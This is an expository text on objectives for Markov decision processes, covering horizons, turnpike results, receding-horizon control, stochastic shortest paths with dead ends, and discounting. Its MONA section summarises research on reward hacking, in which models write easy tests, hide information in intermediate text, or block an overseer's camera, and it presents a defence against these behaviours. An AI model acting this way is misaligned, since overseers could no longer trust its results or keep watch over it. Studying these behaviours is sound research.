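With one step left, an investment has no time to produce a return. With three or more, delaying the investment by a step gains a reward of 1 and loses a reward of 2, so investing immediately is better than waiting a step by exactly 1. The scrap value, which is the value of the position when time runs out, matters most near the end. If the invested position has a scrap value of 1.5, the agent should invest even on the last step.

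In this version the agent never changes its behaviour, because once it invests it has left the first state for good. If investing instead works only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in the first state, the optimal values there for one to five steps left are 1, 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.25. With five steps left the agent should try to invest, and if that fails it should try again with four left. With three left it is indifferent between investing and taking the 1, and with two or one left it should take the 1. Over five steps, this policy, which depends on the number of steps left, is worth 6.25, compared with 6.125 for always investing and 5 for always taking the 1.

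MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a chapter of course notes, writes the policy as πₕ(s) to show that it depends on h, the number of steps remaining, as well as on the state s.

Boutilier and colleagues give an example in which their office robot is carrying neither mail nor coffee, mail is waiting, and the user wants coffee. Once the mail is delivered, the robot earns 1 in each later state, including the last. Once the coffee is delivered, it earns 3 in each. Delivering mail always works, but delivering coffee works only 30% of the time. With two steps left, fetching the mail is worth 1 and fetching the coffee is worth 0.9. With three left, the robot has time for a second attempt at delivering the coffee, so fetching the coffee is worth 2.43 and fetching the mail only 2.

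A deadline also determines how much exploration is worthwhile. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that a gambler with a fixed number of pulls on machines that pay 1 or 0 with unknown probabilities should explore more when the game is longer. Suppose one machine is known to pay 60% of the time, and for the other every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Backward induction over the possible records of wins and losses shows that the gambler should try the unknown machine with four pulls left but not with three. With four pulls left, trying it first gives expected total winnings of 2.433, against 2.4 for the known machine. With three left, it gives 1.783, against 1.8.

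### When a longer horizon stops mattering

In the investment example, the first action is the same for every horizon of three steps or more. Economists call such results turnpike theorems, by analogy with a long car journey, where the best route usually joins the motorway whatever the exact destination.

Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved that in discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, every optimal first decision in the finite-horizon problem is also optimal in the infinite-horizon one once the horizon is long enough.

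The argument is short. Let D be the largest difference, over all states, between V₀ and the infinite-horizon value V\*. Each pass of backward induction multiplies this difference by at most γ. The value of any first action with t steps left is therefore within γᵗD of its infinite-horizon value. If the best action is better than every inferior one by at least Δ over the infinite horizon, no inferior action can come out on top once

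2γᵗD < Δ.

A small example shows why discounting matters. An agent chooses once between two options. Option A gives rewards of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, while option B gives 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Without discounting, A's total is 1 higher than B's at every odd horizon and 1 lower at every even horizon. The better option therefore keeps switching however far the horizon is extended, and the long-run averages are equal.

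With γ = 0.9, A is better over the infinite horizon by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), or about 0.053. The largest infinite-horizon value in any state is about 10.5, so the inequality guarantees the right first choice from 57 steps on. Direct calculation shows that the longest horizon for which B is better is 28 steps, so the guaranteed horizon is nearly twice as long as necessary. Undiscounted problems can also have a turnpike, but a modeller cannot assume that one exists. In the three-branch example, the third branch was best for every horizon above 16 steps.

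### Receding-horizon control

Kaelbling and colleagues distinguish two ways to use an h-step objective. An agent with a deadline takes the best action with h steps left, then the best with h − 1 left, and so on down to 1. Under receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, the agent plans h steps ahead, takes the first action, and then plans h steps ahead again from the state it reaches. Its policy is stationary because it always plans the same number of steps ahead.

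Turnpike results show that if h is long enough for every state, each first action is optimal for the infinite discounted problem, so an agent that keeps taking first actions follows an optimal policy. If h is too short, the losses can continue indefinitely. In the investment example, an agent that looks one step ahead takes the reward of 1 on every step, while one that looks three steps ahead earns 2 on every step after the first.

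Replanning can also make an agent procrastinate. Suppose it earns 0.01 for each step it rests and 10 for submitting a report, after which it earns nothing. The best five-step plan is to rest four times and then submit, for a total of 10.04. An agent with a five-step deadline follows this plan. An agent with a receding horizon of five makes the same plan at every step but carries out only the first action, which is to rest, so it never submits. After 100 steps it has earned 1, whereas resting 99 times and then submitting would have earned 10.99.

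The usual remedy is to give the end of the plan a realistic value instead of 0. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey from a control engineering viewpoint, explains that a better estimate of what follows the plan allows a shorter plan. With a perfect estimate, one step is enough. In the investment example at γ = 0.9, the infinite-horizon values are 18 before investing and 20 after. With these as terminal values, an agent that looks one step ahead values taking the 1 at 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2 and investing at 0.9 × 20 = 18, so it invests. In the turnpike inequality, a better terminal estimate makes D smaller.

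The survey gives two more reasons to use a receding horizon. The planner can include hard limits on states and controls directly in the optimisation, and frequent replanning corrects many of the errors caused by an inaccurate model. These reasons support the receding horizon as an algorithm, but they aren't evidence that anyone cares about only the next h steps.

### Shortening the horizon on purpose

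A designer can also shorten the horizon to make some behaviour suboptimal. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", does this to discourage reward hacking, in which a learning system earns high reward without doing what its designers intended. An ordinary learner chooses each action to maximize the sum of present and future rewards, while a MONA learner maximizes only the reward for the current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

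"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary training in three tasks. In a programming task, a language model writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. Ordinary training encourages it to write easy tests, because its code is then more likely to pass. In a loan-review task, ordinary training can lead a model to hide information in an intermediate text for use in its later decision. In the third task, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a grid. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera stops the agent when it detects one there. An agent with ordinary training can get more reward by blocking the camera's view and then pushing in more boxes. MONA prevented these multi-step strategies without requiring the overseer to detect them.

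Like the investment in our example, blocking the camera earns nothing now but makes larger rewards possible later. A learner with a one-step horizon takes an immediate reward of 1 over the 0 it would get for investing. If an overseer adds an approval reward of more than 1 for investing, the same learner invests.

A MONA learner misses good long-term plans whose early steps the overseer doesn't recognise as useful, so it can end up with less reward than an ordinary learner. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that earns reward within a single step. The comparison with an ordinary learner changes both the horizon and the reward. Moving a box towards the hole earns nothing until the box drops in, so a one-step learner without the overseer's approval would have little reason to start. The experiments support combining a short horizon with approval, but they don't show that a short horizon would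 be useful by itself.

### Deadlines and cut-offs

The number of steps k needs different treatment depending on whether it is part of the problem or someone chose it so that a computation would finish.

Reinke (2020), in *Time adaptive reinforcement learning*, studies real deadlines using the example of choosing a restaurant for lunch. On a relaxed day, only the quality of the food counts. On a busy day, the agent gets the same reward if it arrives within five steps and −10 if it takes longer. The best action then depends on the time left as well as the agent's location. At the same street corner, the agent should choose differently with four steps left than with one. A standard Q-learner performed better when Reinke included the current time step in its state.

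His own method learns a separate value function for each number of steps n, computing the value for n steps from the value for n − 1. This is backward induction with learned estimates in place of known probabilities. He tested it in a grid with seven possible destinations and nine objectives that traded reward against time. After an initial learning phase, it adapted to each new objective immediately, while the standard learner needed about 3,000 episodes for each. Varying the discount factor γ did not fully substitute for varying the deadline, because a collection of learners with different values of γ missed one of the six destinations that offered an efficient trade-off between reward and time.

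The method can misjudge policies under hard deadlines because it applies the objective to the expected reward and the expected number of steps, which Reinke acknowledges is only an approximation. Suppose a route leads to a meal worth 4 and takes either 1 step or 9, with equal probability. The average of 5 steps meets the deadline, so the method values the route at 4. But the agent is late half the time, which scores −10, so the true expected value is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3.

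The opposite problem arises when a task has no time limit but training imposes one. A simulated robot might have to walk indefinitely, but its trainer restarts it every few hundred steps so that it meets a variety of situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule for each kind of limit. If the limit is part of the task, the learner's input should include the remaining time. If the limit exists only for training, the learner should add its estimate of the future value of the state where the episode stopped, as though the episode had continued.

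The second rule matters because a learner normally counts no reward after an episode ends. Suppose an agent stays in one state and earns 1 per step forever, which gives the state a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. If the trainer cuts episodes off after 100 steps and the learner treats each cut as a real ending, one update in every hundred leaves out future reward. The average estimate then satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which gives about 50. The learner has in effect used a discount factor of 0.98 instead of the intended 0.99.

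Pardo and colleagues tested both rules on small artificial problems and on simulated robots. On tasks with real time limits, learners that knew the remaining time did better, and a hopping robot learned to leap forward just before time ran out. On tasks without a real limit, learners that counted the rewards they expected after the cut-off did better than those that treated it as an ending. Software at the time generally used a single "done" signal for both real endings and cut-offs. Since 2022, the widely used Gym interface and its successor Gymnasium have reported them separately, as "terminated" and "truncated".

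Many current systems stop at a goal or after k steps, whichever comes first. In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026), for example, episodes end at a goal and simulated runs stop after H steps. Tolpin describes H as a "computational cutoff". Littman's table does not list a goal combined with a step limit, but his fixed horizon can express it if the agent stays in the goal after reaching it and earns 0 there for the remaining steps.

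Even so, H can change which policy is optimal. Take the two routes from the discussion of goals, where route A arrives in 1 step with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a dead end, and route B always takes 10 steps. With a reward of −1 per step and a cut-off at H ≥ 10, A is worth −(0.9 + 0.1H) and B is worth −10. At H = 50, A is better, with a value of −5.9. B is better only when H is above 91. The total penalty for a dead end is H, just as it was 1/(1 − γ) under discounting, so shortening the simulations to save computing time also reduces the penalty for failure.

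## The case for stopping at the goal

A courier's round or the search for a lost hiker ends when the agent achieves its goal, and the number of steps depends on luck and the policy. Planning researchers call this an indefinite horizon. In lecture slides from 2012, Mausam describes minimising the cost of reaching a goal over an indefinite horizon as the problem planning researchers study most often. Machine learning, economics and operations research mostly study discounted rewards.

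An example from the slides shows why a fixed horizon fits such tasks badly. An agent can take an action with cost 10 that always works, or one with cost 5 that works 40% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. After either one works, a further action with cost 1 reaches the goal. The unreliable action takes 2.5 tries on average, so its expected total cost is 2.5 × 5 + 1 = 13.5, against 11 for the reliable one. But if the sum stops after three steps or fewer, the unreliable action looks better, because the sum omits the cost of later tries. No horizon is obviously right, since there is always some chance that the agent will still be trying when time runs out.

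Stopping at the goal removes the need to choose a horizon or a discount factor. The total is in the same units as the action costs, so a value of 11 means an average total of 11 minutes or 11 pounds. A goal also helps with computation. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) note that researchers have designed planning algorithms to exploit the structure a goal provides, but they warn that strict goal satisfaction may be too restrictive a measure of good behaviour.

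### Stochastic shortest path problems

A stochastic shortest path problem is an MDP with one or more goal states. Once the agent reaches a goal state, it stays there at no cost. In any other state s, taking action a costs c(s, a). A policy's value is its expected total undiscounted cost, and the best policy has the lowest value. When every action has a certain outcome, this is the problem of finding the shortest route on a road map.

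A policy is proper if it reaches a goal with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise. In 1991, Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave two conditions under which the problem is well behaved:

- At least one proper policy exists.
- Every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state.

The first condition ensures that some policy has a finite cost from every state, and the second ensures that only proper policies can. An agent minimising cost will therefore reach the goal, even though the objective does not include the probability of getting there.

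With finitely many states and actions, the lowest expected costs are then the only solution of

J\*(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J\*(s′) ], with J\* = 0 at the goals.

Value iteration starts from any guess, repeatedly replaces the left-hand side with the right-hand side, and converges to this solution. Taking a minimising action in each state gives a stationary optimal policy.

A simple way to satisfy the second condition is to give every action outside the goal a negative reward. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) includes this in its definition, which makes all rewards outside the goals strictly negative. If there are finitely many actions, the reward for each step is at most some fixed negative number, so a run that never ends has a total reward of negative infinity.

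A zero-cost loop breaks the guarantee. Suppose an agent next to the goal can enter it at a cost of 1 or wait at no cost. The recursion becomes J = min(1, J), and every number up to 1 solves it. Value iteration gives 1 if it starts from a guess of 5, but 0 if it starts from 0. The lowest possible cost is 0, because the agent can wait forever, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. Adding a cost of 0.01 for each wait leaves J = 1 as the only solution. From a guess of 0, value iteration then needs 100 sweeps to reach it, because each sweep raises the estimate by 0.01.

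### When the agent can fail

The first condition rules out dead ends, since no policy is proper if even one state has no path to the goal. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, point out that the condition excludes many real problems, such as driving a rover on Mars or moving a robot around a building with staircases. It can also be hard to check whether a model has dead ends.

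If dead ends exist but the agent can avoid them from its starting state, minimising expected cost still makes sense. In our earlier example, route A reaches the goal in 1 step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a dead end, while route B always takes 10 steps. With a cost of 1 per step, A's expected cost is infinite and B's is 10, so B is optimal.

Value iteration over all the states never converges in this case, because the estimated cost of the dead end rises by 1 with every sweep. Route A has the lower estimated cost until the dead end's estimate passes 90, so an algorithm that stops before then will recommend the wrong route. Kolobov and colleagues show that heuristic search can find an optimal policy. It starts from optimistic estimates and updates only the states reachable under the policies that currently look best. As the estimated cost of a dead end grows, the search drops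 policies that lead there.

The problem is harder when every policy might fail. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of breaking down for good before it sets out on either route. Route B now succeeds 99% of the time and route A 89.1%, but both have infinite expected cost, so the objective ranks them equally.

Whether the numbers are costs or rewards matters here too. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) uses a convention from verification software that gives a state infinite value if some policy starting there might never reach the target. When the numbers are costs to be minimised, an infinite total deters such policies. But the paper uses rewards to be maximised, so the infinite value favours any policy that might never arrive.

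Researchers have proposed several replacements for plain expected cost. The table applies them to the original two routes, without the breakdown.

| Criterion | Route A | Route B | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability of success | 0.9 | 1 | B |
| Highest probability, then lowest cost | 0.9, then 1 | 1, then 10 | B |
| Lowest cost, with a penalty D for failure | 1 + 0.1D | 10 | A for D between about 1.1 and 90, B above 90 |
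| Lowest cost, with failure probability at most ε | allowed if ε ≥ 0.1 | always allowed | A if ε ≥ 0.1, B if ε = 0, a random mixture in between |
| Highest expected utility, with a bonus K for success | 0.81 + 0.9K | 0.37 + K | A for K below about 4.5, B above |

The last row assumes a particular utility for cost, explained below.

### Maximising the probability of success

The simplest replacement ignores cost and maximises the probability of ever reaching the goal, which planning researchers call MAXPROB. It is the same as the undiscounted goal indicator. The highest probability of success from each state satisfies

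P\*(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P\*(s′), with P\* = 1 at the goals.

Since no step has a cost, loops have no cost either, and the recursion can have many solutions. At a dead end where the agent stays put, the equation is P = P, which any number satisfies. The correct values are the smallest non-negative solution, and value iteration finds them by starting from 0 at every state except the goals. Kolobov and colleagues use a method that can start from any estimate, but it has to search for loops that keep the estimates at a wrong solution.

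Suilen and colleagues give the same recursion but set the value to 0 in every state from which some policy might fail. Taken literally, this rule gives the start of the two-route example a value of 0, because the agent could choose A. The correct value is 1. The value should be set to 0 only in states where every policy is certain to fail.

Goal probability also treats every way of missing the goal as equally bad. Kolobov and colleagues motivate their strictest criterion with an expedition to the top of Everest, where a dead end means death. A climber who stays at base camp and one who dies both score 0, because neither reaches the summit. The criterion minimises the risk of death only if the expedition has to keep going until it reaches the summit or someone dies. If turning back is acceptable, the modeller has to count a safe return as a goal or give it a separate value.

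The most practical complaint is that the agent has no reason to hurry, since arriving late counts as much as arriving early.

### Probability first, cost second

Kolobov and colleagues fix this by using cost only to break ties. They always prefer a policy with a higher probability of success, and among policies with the same probability, they prefer the one with the lowest expected cost on successful runs. The same year, Florent Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed a similar criterion with weaker assumptions about costs.

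An agent can find the best policy in two stages. It first computes P\*(s) for every state and discards every action that lowers the probability of success. It then removes the dead ends and changes the remaining transition probabilities to

P(s′ | s, a) · P\*(s′) / P\*(s).

These are the probabilities of each transition among the runs that succeed. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, and success is certain from one and 25% likely from the other, then 80% of successful runs pass through the first. The new problem has no dead ends and a proper policy exists, so the agent can solve it as an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem. Solving it also eliminates policies that loop without ever reaching the goal, which the first stage alone does not.

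*Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) presents essentially the same method for software that verifies probabilistic systems, and tests it on the "frozen lake" task, in which a robot crosses an icy grid with walls and holes and sometimes slips sideways. The experiment compares the two-stage method with Storm, a widely used verification program, which maximises only the probability of reaching the target. For five of the randomly generated layouts, the table gives each method's average number of steps on successful runs.

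| Layout | Shortest distance | Two-stage method | Storm | Highest probability of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 76.48 | 76.48 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 18 | 299.75 | 629.16 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 6 | 7.71 | 137.56 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 10 | 11.49 | 5,879.63 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.89 | 149,357.57 | 0.91 |

The two policies for each layout are equally likely to reach the target, but in the last layout Storm's policy takes more than 11,000 times as many steps. The objective doesn't penalise wandering in a safe area, so this isn't a failure of the program. Maximising the probability of success can leave policies with very different step counts tied.

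Even the two-stage policy needs 76 steps on average to cover a distance of 9 in the first layout, because it gives the probability of reaching the goal strict priority. In one layout, the shortest route passes directly above a hole. There, the policy has the robot keep trying to move up, away from the hole, until a slip carries it to the right. This makes the trip much longer but avoids any risk of falling in at that point.

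Under strict priority, any gain in the probability of success, however small, justifies any increase in cost. If route A succeeded 99.99% of the time and route B succeeded slightly more often but took a million steps, B would still rank higher. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, objects that policies chosen this way may be too conservative.

Counting costs only on successful runs causes a different problem. Consider two plans that both succeed 60% of the time:

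- Plan X reaches the goal in 1 step half the time. The other half of the time it needs 9 more steps, and these lead to the goal only 20% of the time.
- Plan Y always takes 4 steps, and the last one leads to the goal 60% of the time.

On successful runs, X takes an average of (0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.6 = 2.5 steps and Y takes 4, so X looks faster. But over all runs, X averages 5.5 steps and Y still averages 4. Most of X's long runs fail, so the first average excludes them.

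*Efficient solutions for stochastic shortest path problems with dead ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and Thiebaux, 2017) proposes a criterion that avoids this, called "min-cost given max-prob". It still puts the probability of success first but counts the cost of every run, including failed runs up to the point where success becomes impossible, which makes Y optimal. This seems the better tie-breaker whenever the fuel or time used in failed attempts also matters.

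### A price on failure

Another approach is to assign a finite penalty D to failure and minimise the expected total. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone with an expensive ticket for a concert in another city that evening. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular flight is much cheaper but has a connection the traveller might miss. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so it makes sense to risk the regular flight.

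In the two-route example, A costs 1 + 0.1D, B costs 10, and giving up at once costs the penalty D. The best choice is therefore to give up when D is below about 1.1, take A when D is between about 1.1 and 90, and take B when D is above 90.

The option to give up is part of the definition. Kolobov and colleagues first considered charging D only when the agent enters a dead end, but this can make a state with some hope cost more than a hopeless one. Suppose D is 90 and the only action in some state costs 9.1 and reaches the goal 10% of the time, otherwise leading to a dead end. The expected cost is 9.1 + 0.9 × 90 = 90.1, which is more than the cost of being in the dead end. They therefore let the agent pay D and stop in any state, which changes the recursion to

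J(s) = min { D, minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ] }.

Giving up works like an extra action that costs D and leads straight to a goal. Since this action is always available, a proper policy always exists, and the standard theory and algorithms for stochastic shortest path problems apply.

Someone has to choose D, and it can be hard to predict what risk of failure a given value will lead to. Kolobov and colleagues describe an agent with two possible actions. One reaches the goal for certain at a cost of 3, and the other costs 1 but is equally likely to reach the goal or a dead end. With D = 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3, so an optimal policy may succeed every time or only half the time.

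A large enough penalty gives priority to the probability of success. Kolobov and colleagues also claim that, above some threshold, the penalty gives the same optimal policies as maximising that probability first and then minimising cost on successful runs, which is their own criterion. They only sketch the proof, and plans X and Y are a counterexample. For D above 45, giving up partway through either plan is never worthwhile, so X costs 5.5 + 0.4D and Y costs 4 + 0.4D. Y is better however large D is, but X is better under the criterion of maximising probability first. A large penalty instead gives the same result as the criterion of Trevizan and colleagues, because both count the cost of failed runs.

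The difference did not show up in their experiments. On 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 gave policies that were optimal under both criteria, and the penalty version was at least ten times faster to solve. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the solution time by at most a factor of 1.5, but this small change depended on heuristics that recognised most dead ends immediately. Without them, solution times rose by orders of magnitude, because the algorithm can raise a dead end's estimated cost by as little as 1 at each update until the estimate reaches D.

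### A limit on the probability of failure

A person may find it easier to say "fail at most 5% of the time" than to choose a numerical penalty for failure. Otsubo therefore minimises expected cost among policies that fail with probability at most ε, a chosen limit. He considers versions that count only successful runs and versions that also count failed runs.

With a limit of 10% or more, route A is allowed, and the best policy takes it. With a limit of 5%, A alone is too risky and B alone is safer than necessary. The best policy is then to toss a fair coin and take A on heads and B on tails. Its probability of failure is exactly 5%, and its average cost over all runs, counted up to any failure, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5.

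Random mixtures are a general feature of problems with two requirements. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) gives the example of a commuter choosing between a bicycle and a train that may be delayed by a strike. The commuter wants a better than 90% chance of arriving within 40 minutes and an average journey under 27 minutes. No plan without randomisation achieves both, but the commuter can achieve them by choosing at random between always waiting for the train and trying the train twice before cycling.

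Main and Randour prove that, with n objectives, mixing at most n + 1 plans can achieve any combination of expected values that a policy can achieve, provided that every policy's expected values are finite. Dead ends can violate this condition by making the total cost infinite. Mixing a few plans can then get as close as we like to any achievable combination, but may not match it exactly.

Some people will object to tossing a coin over a risk of disaster. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies from their work on ethical planning, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. The 5% limit also holds only before the coin lands, since an agent that gets heads then follows a route with a 10% probability of failure. Under a penalty or a strict priority for probability, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so the agent doesn't need to toss a coin.

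The limit is also hard to compute with, because the probability of never arriving depends on an infinite run. Otsubo replaces that probability with E[1 − γ^T], where T is the time to the goal and γ is just below 1. This is never less than the true probability of failure, so any policy that satisfies the approximate limit also satisfies the real one. But it penalises late arrival as well as failure. Route B never fails, yet at γ = 0.99 its approximate failure probability is 9.6%, so a 5% limit would exclude it. At γ = 0.999, the figure is 1.0% and B is allowed.

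### A utility for cost and success

A penalty treats every extra unit of cost as equally bad. Freire and Delgado's *GUBS* (short for "goals with utility-based semantics") proposes a more flexible trade-off between cost and reaching the goal. A run's utility is u(c), which falls as its total cost c rises, plus a bonus K if the run reaches the goal. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility.

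Suppose u(c) = e^(−0.1c), which is 1 at zero cost and approaches 0 as the cost grows. Route A has an expected utility of 0.9 × (0.905 + K), because a run that enters the dead end keeps adding costs forever and has a utility of 0. Route B has an expected utility of 0.368 + K, so Route A is better when K is below about 4.5.

For any K above 1, every successful run has a higher utility than every failed one. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* emphasises that this doesn't give strict priority to the probability of success. With K = 2, the agent still chooses route A and accepts a 10% chance of failure to save nine steps.

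The main drawback is that the best action can depend on the cost the agent has already accumulated. Suppose K = 2 and the agent reaches the fork between A and B with accumulated cost c. Saving nine steps adds less utility as c grows, while the bonus stays the same, so A is better for c up to 8 and B is better from 9 on. A policy based only on the agent's location cannot make this switch. The planner can add the accumulated cost to the state, but this may make the number of states very large.

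Later work has focused on this computational problem. *GUBS criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2023) develops the approach for several kinds of utility, including the exponential kind used above. *Arbitrary trade-offs between cost and probability-to-goal and heuristic search algorithm* (Crispino, 2023) compares value iteration with a heuristic search that examines only part of the enlarged problem. The search can be faster when a good heuristic is available or the state space is very large, and value iteration, which is simpler, can be faster otherwise. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado) instead estimates the value of actions from sampled runs.

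The modeller also has to choose both u and K, while a penalty requires only D. For a traveller who will lose the price of a ticket, D is easy to find and past spending shouldn't affect the decision. The extra flexibility of u and K is useful when the tenth hour of delay matters less than the first, or when the loss from failure can't be expressed as a single sum of money.

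## The case for discounting

Many tasks have neither a deadline nor a goal that ends them. A shop, for example, restocks its shelves every night for as long as it stays in business. Simply adding up the rewards is of little use for comparing policies in such tasks, because good and bad policies can both have an infinite total. Discounting avoids this problem while still counting every reward.

### The discounted sum and its recursion

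Over an infinite horizon, the discounted sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. If every reward lies between −M and M, the term for step t lies between −γᵗM and γᵗM. The series M + γM + γ²M + … adds up to M/(1 − γ), so every reward sequence has a finite discounted sum. Rewards can also grow without limit if they grow slowly enough. At γ = 0.95, the sum stays finite if they grow by 3% a step, because 1.03 × 0.95 is below 1, but not if they grow by 6%, because 1.06 × 0.95 is above 1.

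Discounting also makes the recursion for V\* easy to solve. Suppose two guesses at V\* differ by at most e in any state, and we put each into the right-hand side of the recursion. For a given state and action, the reward is the same for both guesses, and the expected values of the next state differ by at most e. Multiplying by γ reduces this bound to γe. Choosing the best action cannot widen the gap, because if every action's value changes by at most γe, so does the largest. Applying the recursion once therefore multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ.

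Value iteration therefore converges from any starting guess, since each pass changes the values by at most γ times as much as the pass before. The recursion also has only one solution. If there were two, a pass would leave both unchanged but would also have to bring them closer together, which is impossible.

The factor γ determines how many passes this takes. Reducing an error of 100 to 0.01 takes at most 88 passes at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99. Littman gives a rule for stopping earlier. If no state's value changed by as much as ε on the last pass, the policy that looks best under the current values is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of optimal. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.18 at γ = 0.9 and 1.98 at γ = 0.99.

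The same reasoning explains Howard's result that, with finitely many states and actions, taking a maximising action in each state is optimal. The one-step recursion for this stationary policy also has only one solution, and V\* satisfies it, so V\* is the policy's value. No other policy does better, even one that uses the whole history. If an agent follows such a policy for n steps and then receives V\* of the state it has reached as a final reward, the recursion implies that its expected discounted total is at most V\* of the starting state. Replacing that final reward with the rewards the policy actually collects after step n changes the total by at most γⁿ times a constant, and this bound goes to zero as n grows.

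If there are infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. *Objectives* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives an example with one state and actions 1, 2, 3 and so on, where action a earns 1 − 1/a. Action a + 1 always earns more than action a, so no policy is optimal.

Unlike the theory of stochastic shortest paths, this argument doesn't require a proper policy to exist, and it allows zero-cost loops. For the agent that could wait beside the goal at no cost, discounting changes the recursion to J = min(1, γJ). The only solution is now J = 0, but the optimal policy is still to wait forever.

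### What the discount factor can stand for

Interest is one reason to care less about later rewards, whereas mathematical convenience is not. At an interest rate of i per step, 1 received now grows to 1 + i by the next step, so γ = 1/(1 + i). At 5% a year, γ is about 0.952, and 100 received in ten years is worth about 61 now. This reasoning applies to money, which the owner can lend, but not to relief from pain, which can't earn interest.

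A second reading treats γ as the chance of surviving each step. Let L be the number of steps the agent lives, with probability (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹ of being exactly n. This is a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1 − γ). The agent collects rₜ only if it lives longer than t steps, and the chance of that is

(1 − γ)γᵗ + (1 − γ)γᵗ⁺¹ + (1 − γ)γᵗ⁺² + … = γᵗ.

The expected plain sum over the agent's life therefore includes each rₜ with weight γᵗ:

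E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(L−1)] = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the earlier three-branch example, the second branch had a discounted sum of 59.0 at γ = 0.9. Under the survival reading, the agent has a 59% chance of surviving the five-step wait, after which it collects 10 per step for an average of ten steps.

The identity holds only if the chance of death is the same in every state and after every action. If some actions are more dangerous than others, the modeller has to include that danger in the transition probabilities or let γ vary. The identity also describes an average over lifespans, so it doesn't justify discounting to someone who cares about the unluckiest life.

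Van Roy mentions a closely related interpretation, in which the agent returns to its starting state with probability 1 − γ after each step instead of dying. The long-run average reward of this restarting process is (1 − γ) times the discounted sum, so both objectives rank policies from that starting state in the same order.

Many writers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. It equals both the mean lifespan and the total weight on all steps. Littman uses it to explain why a stationary policy is enough. Unlike an agent with a fixed deadline, an agent with a constant chance of surviving each step always expects 1/(1 − γ) more steps, so it has no reason to act differently when it returns to a state later.

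Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, but the first 100 steps carry only 63% of the total weight, and it takes 459 steps to reach 99%. The horizon is also sensitive to small changes in γ. Pitis (2019) notes in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10%. Interpreting γ also requires knowing the length of a step, since 0.95 per year is equivalent to about 0.996 per month.

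### Koopmans and preferences over time

A different line of argument starts from what a reasonable ranking of futures should look like. The economist Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considered consumption programmes, which list what someone consumes in every period of an endless future. He did not assume a preference for earlier satisfaction. He showed that simple postulates imply it, at least for broad classes of programmes. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains the five postulates:

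- Continuity: a slight change in a programme doesn't change its value drastically.
- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can affect the value.
- Non-complementarity: the ranking of options for the first period doesn't depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows doesn't depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: if two programmes share the same first period, deleting it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.
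- Boundedness: some programme is at least as good as all others, and some programme is at least as bad.

*Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) repairs technical gaps in this work and gives conditions that hold exactly when a person ranks programmes by a discounted sum of utilities. It keeps stationarity, sensitivity and a mild form of continuity, and assumes that the person can rank any two programmes consistently. It also requires that trade-offs between today and tomorrow don't depend on what comes later. It replaces boundedness with two conditions: every programme must be exactly as good as some constant one, and changes far enough in the future must not overturn a strict preference between a programme and a constant one.

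The discounted form follows in three steps. Independence of trade-offs and stationarity together make the value a sum with one term per period, u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + …, where xₜ is consumption in period t. Under stationarity, postponing two programmes by a period doesn't change their ranking, so u₂(x₁) + u₃(x₂) + … must rank programmes exactly as the original sum does. Two such sums can agree on every ranking only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from added constants. Each period's utility function is therefore the same multiple γ of the previous period's. The condition on the remote future requires γ to be below 1, because otherwise an improvement a million periods away would matter at least as much as the same improvement today.

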